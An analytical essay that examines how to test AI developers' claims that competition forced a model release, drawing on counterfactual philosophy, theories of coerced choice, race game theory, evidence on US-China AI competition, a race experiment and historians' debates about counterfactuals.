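# Testing the claim that an AI developer would have been forced to act anyway

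## What the claim says

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes explain a release by saying that they had no choice, or that a competitor would have done the same thing if they had held back. Governments that went to war and firms sued over some harm have defended themselves similarly. Such a defence rests on a counterfactual claim, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe events that never took place, and historians, political scientists, philosophers and courts have long argued over how to test these claims. Testing one requires knowing what the speaker is asserting, which is often unclear.

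In an invented example, laboratory A releases a new AI model in March. When reporters ask why it did not wait, its director answers that A had to release the model because laboratory B would have released a comparable one in April. This answer contains a counterfactual. Its antecedent is the supposed change ("if A had waited"), and its consequent is what the director says would have followed ("B would have released in April"). The answer also contains a time window, the period within which the act was supposedly bound to happen, which here is about a month.

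### Three claims in one answer

The director may be making any of three claims. The compulsion claim is that A had no acceptable alternative when it acted. The same-actor claim is that without the pressure that actually moved A, some other pressure would soon have forced A to act. The replacement claim is that if A had held back, someone else would have done the same thing. These claims are easy to confuse because B's April release is both what A says it feared and what A says would have happened in place of its own action.

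Yet any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose that A depends on a single loan and that B is about to launch a paid service. The lender, alarmed by B's plans, will renew the loan only if A publishes a downloadable model in March. Without the loan, A will go bankrupt. A is under no other pressure to publish, and B would never release a downloadable model. Then the compulsion claim is true, but the other two are false, because A would have published nothing without B's plans, and nobody else would have published a downloadable model if A had held back.

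In another case, A has ample savings and could wait out B's launch at a modest loss, but it also has a contract with a ruinous penalty for failing to release by the end of May. B's model is about to fail its final tests, and B would then drop it. A releases in March out of rivalry. The compulsion claim is false because A could have waited, and the replacement claim is false because B would not have released its model. The same-actor claim is true because the contract would have forced A to release by the end of May. If there were no contract and B's model were going to pass its tests, only the replacement claim would be true. A would not have needed to release in March or later, but B would have released a comparable model in April.

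So a document proving that B was ready for April would strongly support the replacement claim, but it would leave the compulsion claim open because it would not show what A would have lost from B's launch.

### Judging what would have happened

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts two sentences about the murder of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. The replacement claim has the form of the second sentence. It needs evidence that somebody besides A was in a position to act, and the fact that a model came out in March is not such evidence.

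Most philosophers start from the account of such sentences that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out around 1970. On this account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the possible situations that make its antecedent true and are otherwise most like what actually happened. In Lewis's exact version, "if A had waited, B would have released" is true when some situation in which A waits and B releases departs less from reality than any in which A waits and B does not release. The situations that count are therefore ones in which B has the staff, the model and the plans that it really had. Situations in which A waits and an earthquake destroys B's data centre are also possible, but they are too unlike reality to matter.

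"Most like" cannot mean most similar overall, as the philosopher Kit Fine showed with an example about President Nixon. Suppose Nixon had a button that launched nuclear missiles. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But our world, where no nuclear war occurred, is far more similar to one where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles than to one where war follows. Lewis replied with a ranking of what matters. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature comes first, then matching real history exactly for as long as possible, then avoiding even small breaches. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. For laboratory A, this means keeping history as it was until just before March, changing A's decision, and letting events run on from there. We can't prefer one course of events to another because it ends in a market like today's. Nor can we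 infer that if A had waited, it must have been because B's project had already collapsed.

Critics find likeness too loose a basis for an account of counterfactuals. Lewis conceded that it is vague, but thought counterfactuals were equally vague. One rival account uses causal models. The analyst writes down what depends on what, cuts the links that led to A's decision, sets the decision to "wait", and works out the rest. Both approaches need some limit on what may change along with the antecedent, and two rules help set it. Cotenability requires the change to be compatible with whatever else the argument keeps fixed, and minimal rewrite requires it to alter as little of the known past as possible.

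Adding a small detail to the "if" clause can reverse the conclusion. It may be true that if A had waited, B would have released in April, and also true that if A had waited and had told B so, B would have spent another six months on testing. Both can be true because the added detail changes which situations are being considered. Someone who says "if we had waited" should therefore say what kind of waiting they mean.

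Chains of counterfactuals are just as unreliable. Suppose A released its model in March, and B, beaten to the market, delayed its own launch until the summer. If A had waited, B would have released in April. If B had released in April, A's model would already have been on sale, since A released in March. It does not follow that if A had waited, its model would already have been on sale. Both conditionals are true, but the second assumes A's March release, which the first supposes did not happen. Arguments about races between companies often chain together many more conditionals, which makes the error harder to see.

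It is much harder to show that B would have released in April than that it might have. On one common view, admitting that B might not have released contradicts the claim that it would have.

### What "forced" means

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who asked whether workers are forced to sell their labour, held that a person is forced to do something when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if they have unacceptable ones. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti based her definition of voluntary choice on a similar idea. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) gives her definition as follows: a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because the alternatives they believe they face are unacceptable. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti (2008) judges acceptability by an objective standard of well-being rather than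 by the person's tastes, so an option that would leave someone without food, water or shelter would be unacceptable.

Being forced in this sense differs from physical impossibility. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two cases from Olsaretti that show the difference. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but her staying is forced, because she stays only to avoid dying on the way. Wendy lives in a city behind a fence that she cannot cross, but she stays voluntarily, because she likes it there. Laboratory A could certainly have left its model on its own computers in March; the dispute is over whether that option was acceptable.

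A large loss is not enough either. Colburn argues that the loss must be so large that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear it, and that each alternative must be unacceptable in itself, not merely so much worse than another option that choosing it would be irrational. This matters for competition, because a firm may find that releasing is its best option whatever its rival does (game theorists call this dominance) and still have a tolerable alternative. The theory was not developed for companies. A company's nearest equivalent to starvation is probably insolvency, or losing whatever it needs to keep operating; a smaller market share would not qualify. The threshold is open to argument, so anyone who says a developer was "forced" should say where they set it.

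It is harder to show that A was forced to act if ruin was a distant prospect. Colburn considers a heavy drinker who will die early unless he stops. Colburn thinks the drinker is not forced to give up, because one more drink is unlikely to kill him, and a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the part made now is non-voluntary. Similarly, even if a laboratory that always waits will eventually fail, it does not follow that A could not have waited until May.

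Suppose next that the director says A had to go first because B is careless and somebody responsible needed to set the standard. Colburn denies that moral reasons like this one force anyone to act. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond may think he has no acceptable alternative to saving it, but he isn't acting to avoid a terrible loss to himself, and it would be odd to call the rescue involuntary. If Colburn is right, the director's reason may justify going first, but it isn't evidence that A was forced to.

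A chooser may overlook an alternative or fear a danger that isn't real, and Olsaretti's definition of voluntary action depends on what the chooser believes. In one of Colburn's cases, a robber points an empty gun at a bank manager, Hilda, who believes it is loaded and opens the safe. On Olsaretti's definition she acts non-voluntarily, even though she had an acceptable alternative, which was to refuse. A second manager, Grace, faces a loaded gun but believes it is empty, and she opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though she had no acceptable alternative.

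A compulsion claim is about the alternatives that existed. If A sincerely believed that B planned an April launch, but B had never planned one, A was in Hilda's position, and it is accurate to say only that A believed it was forced. The same goes for a laboratory that never considered releasing its model to a small group of testers. It may truthfully say that it saw no alternative, even though one existed. Whether it should have looked harder is a separate question, as Colburn says of people in Hilda's position.

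### Forced, or willing anyway

Grace's case illustrates the other half of Olsaretti's definition, which is that the person must also act because the alternatives are unacceptable. Bornschein describes a worker who knows that the alternative to his job is starvation but who works there voluntarily, because he would choose the same job even if he had acceptable alternatives.

This means that two familiar excuses conflict. "This pressure forced me" implies that the speaker would not have acted then without the pressure, at least if nothing else would have taken its place. "I would have acted anyway" implies that the pressure made no difference to whether the speaker acted. A director who says that B's plans forced the March release, and that A had always intended to release in March, contradicts the first statement with the second. Claiming mixed motives does not remove the contradiction. Colburn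 holds that an act with a second sufficient reason behind it is voluntary, because the person is not acting only to escape the bad alternatives, though he admits that it may be very hard to know in practice whether a given act had such a reason.

"I would have been forced anyway" is a more demanding claim. It requires a backup cause, which is a second cause that would have produced the outcome if the first had been absent. A handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* presents Harry Frankfurt's example of a man named Jones, who acts on his own motive but also faces a threat that would have made him act if he had lacked that motive. The threat is real, but it doesn't cause his action. In laboratory A's case, the backup cause could be the penalty clause in the May contract. The speaker has to name the backup cause, because nobody can check a claim that "something would have forced us".

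The backup may also be another actor, as it is in every replacement claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees her pull the trigger and doesn't fire. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Hers shatters it, and his flies through the space where the bottle had been. If the first assassin or Suzy had done nothing, the dictator would still have died and the bottle would still have broken, but the first assassin still killed the dictator and Suzy still broke the bottle. So even if a replacement claim is true, A caused what A did. Whether the claim excuses A is a moral question. An investigator could find Billy's rock afterwards, but the second assassin never fired, so the case that he would have has to rest on his preparations.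 The same applies to B if it shelved its model after A's release.

### "Inevitable", and by when

The bottle would have broken a moment later without Suzy, and B's model would have arrived a month after A's. Whether A's decision made a difference depends on whether a later event counts as the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Jonathan Bennett's in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett says that, by common sense, the rain is a cause of the delay but not of the fire. A's release made an event happen earlier instead of later. The decision made no difference to whether a model of this kind reached the public by the end of April, but it determined whether one did so in March. A director who argues that B would have released such a model anyway has therefore conceded that A advanced the date by a month.

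The word "inevitable" obscures this concession because it sets no time limit. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the belief that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is bound to arrive, points out that the word covers the whole future, and that almost anything will happen over so long a period. A speaker can then move from "this will happen eventually" to "we may as well do it now", which the essay compares to reasoning that since one will die some day, one might as well die today. It proposes the term "n-inevitable" instead, meaning inevitable within n years. The essay also denies that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years, but one can use the notation without accepting that forecast.

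Fixing n helps a good deal, because a speaker can otherwise make the claim safer by lengthening the window. Whatever is inevitable within one year is also inevitable within ten, but a longer window makes the claim less informative about the decision in March. The claim also needs to specify who is assumed to wait. Evidence that B is eager supports "inevitable even if A waits" but not "inevitable even if A and B both wait."

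A claim that anyone can test therefore has to state five things. In laboratory A's case the director would need to give:

1. the actor, here laboratory A;
2. the act, which is releasing this model to the public, as opposed to announcing it or lending it to testers;
3. the pressure, namely B's planned launch and the loss it would have inflicted on A;
4. the time window, that is, why the release had to come in March and could not wait until May;
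5. the alternative that the claim rules out, such as a two-month delay or a release to a few customers, and what made it unacceptable.

The other two claims fit the same form with some changes. For a same-actor claim, the pressure to name is the penalty clause, which is the backup, and the window runs to the end of May. For a replacement claim, the actor is B, the pressure is whatever would have led B to launch in April, and the alternative to rule out is that B would have waited too.

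## When competition leaves an actor no choice

Laboratory A's director blames the March release on competition. If competition left the laboratory no choice, the director's wishes made no difference, and anyone else in charge would have released the model too. Philosophers of economics and political scientists have asked when a situation can fully explain an action.

### One way out, or several

In a 1972 article, the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis distinguished single-exit situations, which leave a rational actor only one thing to do, from multiple-exit situations, which leave several. His model of a single exit was the firm under perfect competition, where many small firms sell identical goods at a price that none of them can influence. A firm that charges more loses its customers, and one that lets its costs rise goes bankrupt. An economist can predict what such a firm will do without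 knowing whether its owner is greedy or public-spirited, provided the owner wants to stay in business. In a market with a few large sellers, by contrast, each seller's best price or launch date depends on how the others will respond, which it can only guess, and a firm with comfortable profits can survive a bad guess. To explain what that firm does, an economist has to look at how its managers think and what they want.

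The political scientist Arnold Wolfers made a similar point about states in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). When a house is on fire, almost everyone inside runs for the exits, and an observer can explain the rush without studying anyone's character. If the house is merely too warm, some people leave, some open a window and some stay put. Wolfers thought that states resemble the people in the burning house when their survival is at stake, and that their leaders' preferences matter more when it isn't. His example also suggests checking whether people of very different temperaments behave alike, as they should if there is only one way out.

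A market of a few large AI developers looks more like the overheated house. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that users care about cost, speed, style and reliability as well as capability, so a developer without the best model can still compete. But they also report signs that models are becoming interchangeable and that users switch between them for price and convenience. The more this happens, the more developers resemble Latsis's small firms, which have thin margins and little room for delay. Arbel and Tokson think it is hard to know whether any developer will find a lasting way to keep its customers.

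Evidence about the market as a whole can't show whether competition left a particular developer no choice, because developers in the same market can be in very different positions. A late launch might bankrupt a start-up that depends on its next funding round, while a company with another profitable business could absorb the loss.

### The race argument

People who say that competition forced them to act are usually relying on an argument with three premises:

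1. Rivals will go ahead.
2. Falling behind them is unacceptable.
3. Holding back changes nothing, because it neither slows the rivals nor makes anyone safer.

Speakers conclude that they have to go ahead as well. The argument needs all three premises. If the actor could bear to fall behind, it was not forced. If holding back would have led its rivals to hold back too, it could have escaped the pressure by waiting. Speakers often leave unstated the premise that rivals would not hold back in response, although it is the easiest to doubt.

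Suppose laboratories A and B must each either race or hold back. The table shows invented payoffs for each combination of choices, with A's first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (10 rather than 6) or races (4 rather than 2). The same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each, although they would have had 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

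This does not yet show that A was forced to race, since a payoff of 2 could mean either a small profit or bankruptcy.

The table also leaves out accidents. Suppose racing makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both laboratories whoever caused it. We can represent this risk by subtracting 3 from each laboratory's payoff if one races and 6 if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
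|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −1 | −2, −2 |

Racing is no longer always better for A. If B holds back, A still does slightly better by racing (7) than by holding back (6), but if B races, A does better by holding back (−1) than by racing (−2). If *p* is the probability that B races, A can expect 7 − 9*p* from racing and 6 − 7*p* from holding back, so racing is better only if *p* is below one half. A's reason to race therefore weakens as B becomes more likely to race, which reverses the usual argument that a rival's determination to race is a reason for racing.

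The result depends on the size of the accident loss. If each racing laboratory reduces both players' payoffs by less than 2, racing is always better, as in the first table. If it reduces them by more than 4, holding back is always better. The figure of 3 lies between these limits.

Whether A is forced to race also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. Suppose the danger lowers each laboratory's payoff by 5 if one races and by 6 if both do, so that the first racer creates nearly all of the danger. If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets −3 by holding back and −2 by racing. A should now do whatever B does. A developer who says "the risk is there with or without us" is describing this case, and needs evidence that its own entry adds little to the danger.

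### The strongest case for racing, and the reply

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) work through similar tables for states. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They oppose racing but set out the case for it at length.

The argument for racing is that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An authoritarian state could use such a lead to entrench its rule everywhere, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. Three further considerations support speed. AGI that did what its makers intended could cure diseases and raise living standards, so people would benefit from having it earlier. Safety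 researchers may need more capable systems to study and to use as assistants, in which case slowing AI development would also slow safety work. AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a very large one.

Another argument is that a lead is itself good for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) attribute it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He argues that a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, and can then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

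If all this is right, falling behind is a danger like a house fire, because the loser might never recover. An argument based on that danger is much stronger than one about market share.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin their reply with a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because they think advocates of racing underestimate the danger. The catastrophes they consider include AI escaping human control, deliberate misuse, and a preventive war by a state that fears losing. A technical method for making AI do as its makers intend would not prevent misuse or war, and the laws and treaties that might do so take time to negotiate. Racing also shortens the time for technical work. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half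 as long to learn from the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the lone racer may not achieve domination. That might require a wide lead over rivals, who could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Arbel and Tokson add that self-improving AI, which they treat as a possible argument for a lasting lead, would have to improve exponentially, whereas diminishing returns are normal in technology, and hardware and electricity could become bottlenecks. None of this rules out a decisive lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their own considerations inconclusive.

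After both changes, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The two philosophers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, since racing in their revised table never does worse than holding back and does better against a rival that races. They warn readers to attend only to the order of the numbers, but this result follows from that order.

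Their case against racing therefore depends on rejecting the premise that restraint changes nothing. They argue that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race, while one that holds back can use deterrence, or agreements backed by inspection and penalties, to keep its rival from racing. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is.

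### Racing without being in a race

Developers often support the premise about rivals by pointing to how fast everyone is moving. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this speed is not enough to establish the premise. She imagines chess champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. Likewise, many people may be building AI fast even though doing so is not in their interest.

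Grace also describes cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse in its own square just because other cities are pulling horses in. She thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination with rivals they assume will not change course. Both justifications hold only if the incentives actually reward speed.

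Grace's argument works best when the danger comes from the technology itself, as with AI that its makers might not control. In ordinary commerce, a rival that rushes foolishly can still take a competitor's customers. A developer could accept her point about superintelligence and still say that B's launch would have bankrupted it.

Recent history also gives some reason to doubt that the first developer keeps its advantage. Arbel and Tokson recall that Google developed and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason through problems in extended steps. It said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.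 If followers can catch up this quickly, falling behind is less damaging, though a firm might still run out of money before it caught up. The o1 example also suggests that holding back can make a difference, since a leader that waits may delay its rivals in learning what works.

### "China will do it anyway"

Much of the public argument about AI races concerns the United States and China. Arbel and Tokson collect statements by American politicians of both parties. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect control over AI. Companies have used the same reasoning. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". These statements are evidence of what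 Americans believe or want others to believe, but they are little evidence of Chinese plans.

There is better evidence that China could go ahead. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and DeepSeek's quick response to o1 fits that trend. A competitor so close behind could plausibly replace an American developer that stopped. But the same figures suggest that a country two percent behind is still in the contest, so they strengthen the first premise of the race argument but weaken the second.

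Whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first is a separate question. In a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz judged in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and was mostly interested in particular applications. A US congressional commission had recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Mateusz reports the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to gain a decisive advantage through AGI.

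More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has loosened export controls on advanced chips, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. As evidence on the other side, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

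Public silence is weak evidence that no programme exists, because a government with a secret one would be silent too. Spending and the movement of researchers are harder to hide. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited low government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. The evidence as a whole supports the claim that China will keep building capable AI, but gives much less support to the claim that China would race for superintelligence whatever the United States did.

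That last condition is essential because "China will do it anyway" is a claim about what China would do if the United States held back. Mateusz recalls that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons. An American crash programme could have a similar effect on China, and its supporters would then cite China's response as proof that they had been right. Mateusz adds that a country can win a race and still be worse off than if there had been no race. Advocates therefore need to compare racing with the best alternative, not just victory with defeat.

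A company that borrows this argument must also show that its country's lead depended on the company's own actions. Even if the United States had to stay ahead of China, it would not follow that laboratory A had to release its model in March, since other American laboratories would have kept working during a two-month delay. If B is American and would have released a comparable model in April, as A's director says, then the country's lead hardly depended on A.

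### A race between paid volunteers

Researchers can watch people compete in a simplified AI race, though they cannot rerun the real one with different rivals. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the study. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

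Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

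Unsafe choices also carried a risk. A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the race to a setback, and the probability of a setback rose with their share of Unsafe choices. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, always choosing Unsafe was not the best reply to every opponent. Over nine rounds, the average length implied by the rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent could expect about 109 units in the 10 percent group, 49 in the 60 percent group and only 12 in the 90 percent group. But against the same Safe opponent, a single Unsafe choice would have been enough to win, and it was worth about 99 units even in the 90 percent group. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, always choosing Safe earned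 about 5 units, less than always choosing Unsafe earned in any group.

The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. They expected more Safe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. A participant's general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. So even where the incentive to race was strongest, participants chose Safe in more than a third of their decisions. By Wolfers's check, they were not compelled to race, though with £2 at stake nobody had reason to act as if they were.

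The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This result is less secure than it looks because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model that the researchers had preregistered.

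The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

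If players respond to each other's last move, restraint may make a difference, because a Safe choice would make the opponent's next choice more likely to be Safe. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next. The setback also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm rivals and bystanders. Finally, every participant had a competitor, so researchers would need a comparison group that developed the same technology without one to measure how far competition itself pushes people towards unsafe choices.

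## Why many historians distrust counterfactual speculation

An experimenter can study how competition affects people by setting up a second group without competitors. Historians cannot do this, because every war, revolution and product launch happens once. Many historians conclude that they should not ask what would otherwise have happened. Their reasons are relevant to a developer's excuse that it would have been forced to act anyway, because the excuse is an answer to that question.

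### Carr: history is about what happened

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed talk of alternatives to the Russian Revolution as "a parlour game with the might-have-beens of history". On this view, a historian's job is to explain what did happen. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) breaks Carr's complaint into three charges: writers of counterfactual history choose their turning points arbitrarily, invent what follows, and reach the conclusion they wanted.

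Carr's critics answer that explaining an event requires naming causes, and that naming a cause commits a historian to a view about what would have happened without it. Levy points out that Carr himself called history a study of causes. A historian who writes that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War implies that without the assassination the war would probably not have broken out, or not when it did. The political scientist James Fearon concluded that people who argue over which cause mattered most are arguing over which alternative history is most plausible. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) cites Carr's own argument that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

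This reply often claims too much. As the example of the two assassins shows, something can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it. The philosopher Daniel Nolan notes in *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals* (2013) that defenders of counterfactual history sometimes overlook such cases.

Nolan defends counterfactuals by appealing to how historians work. An engineer can explain why a bridge collapsed by calculating the stresses in its girders, but historians seldom have such a model and must rely on informed judgement. Suppose a historian wonders whether the Persian king Darius III caused Alexander's victory at Issus by fleeing the battlefield. A natural way to decide is to ask what would have happened if he had stayed. If Alexander's men would soon have killed or captured him, his flight mattered less than if his army could have fought on. Nolan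 thinks historians would find causes much harder to judge if they refused to reason this way, though he doesn't think they have to.

People in the past also reasoned counterfactually, and historians have to explain that reasoning too. Nolan describes American officials who believed that Stalin would not have withdrawn from northern Iran in 1946 if President Truman had not threatened force. That belief encouraged them to stand up to the Soviet Union later, whether or not it was true. The historian Niall Ferguson argues more generally that people chose between futures they could only imagine, so historians have to recover those imagined futures too. He therefore favours alternatives that contemporaries themselves considered. In laboratory A's case, a memo from February about what B might do would be ordinary historical evidence.

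Carr's blanket ban therefore fails, but his charges of arbitrariness and bias may still be true of any particular counterfactual.

### Oakeshott and Thompson: where is the evidence?

The philosopher Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". He held that historians should ask only what the evidence requires them to conclude did happen, never what might or must have happened. Many professional historians share his concern. Rebecca Onion, writing in Aeon (2015), explains that historians judge one another by how well they find and interpret sources, and that these standards give little guidance when a writer speculates beyond the sources.

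The historian E. P. Thompson called "counterfactual fictions" unhistorical and added an obscenity. This is more abuse than argument, and it fits novels about a Nazi victory better than it fits much of the work historians do. Some of that work uses counterfactuals that are hardly fiction. Lebow describes how Jay Winter estimated Britain's losses in the First World War by age. Winter used pre-war life insurance records to project death rates for 1914 to 1918 as if there had been no war, then compared them with the real rates.

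Lebow responds to the demand for evidence by arguing that factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. Documents rarely prove why somebody acted, so historians infer motives from a person's character, goals and past behaviour. Lebow and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein spent several years on a book about cold war crises. They searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but still had no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev made some of their key decisions.

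Evidence can also count against a counterfactual. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy officials and many scholars argued that Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had acted more decisively in earlier confrontations. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop an open shipment. By then, in Lebow's view, the mistaken counterfactual had helped shape many other decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam.

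This reply is a good argument against banning counterfactuals, but it doesn't fully answer Oakeshott's objection. Levy, who defends counterfactual history, accepts that nobody can test a counterfactual directly, because the supposed conditions never existed. Researchers can only test related evidence, such as the intentions that people recorded or the general pattern that the argument relies on, and if someone offers neither, readers have to take the claim on trust.

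It may also be unclear what would be left if an event were taken out of the past, because events are so closely connected. In *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the extreme case of Nazi Germany having mobile phones. He says Hitler might then have won the war, but a world with mobile phones in the 1940s would differ so much from the real one that we may not be able to say anything about it.

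This objection is stronger the larger the supposed change. Franz Ferdinand's murder in 1914 was nearly an accident. One conspirator had already failed, and Gavrilo Princip got his chance only because the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him. A historian can suppose that the driver kept to the planned route and leave Europe's armies, alliances and governments as they were. Supposing that laboratory A waited two months likewise requires changing little else. Supposing that nobody had ever tried to build advanced AI would require changing so much else that the objection would apply in full.

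### Evans: long chains, powerful leaders and wishful thinking

Richard J. Evans, a historian of modern Germany, made the fullest recent case against counterfactual history in *Altered Pasts* (2013), the book that Sunstein was reviewing. One of his objections is that speculation extends too far, skipping too many links between the first change and the last result. In 1972, for example, the historian Barbara Tuchman imagined that Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai had asked to meet President Roosevelt in 1945. The United States might then have stopped supporting Mao's opponents, Mao might not have come to see it as an enemy, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam might never have happened.

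Defenders of counterfactuals largely agree with him. Levy points out that the probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, a chain of two steps has a 64 percent chance of holding, a chain of five about 33 percent, and a chain of ten about 11 percent. Fearon illustrated the problem with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple fixed rules. Even these grids behave regularly only in the short term. He proposed that researchers judge counterfactuals only when the span is short and they understand the mechanisms well.

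The historians' strongest objection is that a long chain of events can be improbable even when each step is likely. This applies to many arguments about AI. The claim "If A had waited, B would have released in April" has one main step. A longer version might be that if A had waited, B would have taken the lead, investors would have moved to B, A's best researchers would have followed, and A's work on safety would have ended.

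However, the calculation covers only one route to an outcome, and other routes may lead to the same outcome. Levy notes that some trends, such as the value of the stock market as a whole, are easier to predict over a long period than a short one.

Evans also thinks that counterfactual writers give individual politicians imaginary power over "massive historical forces". In one essay he discusses, Benjamin Franklin prevents the American Revolution by calming the colonists' discontent. Ferguson presented his collection of counterfactual essays as an antidote to historical determinism, so Evans has some reason to suspect that the genre favours free choice.

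But scholars can also use counterfactuals to argue that a leader made little difference. Levy's main example is a study by the political scientist Frank Harvey, who asked whether the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had won the presidency in 2000. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars dispute this conclusion.

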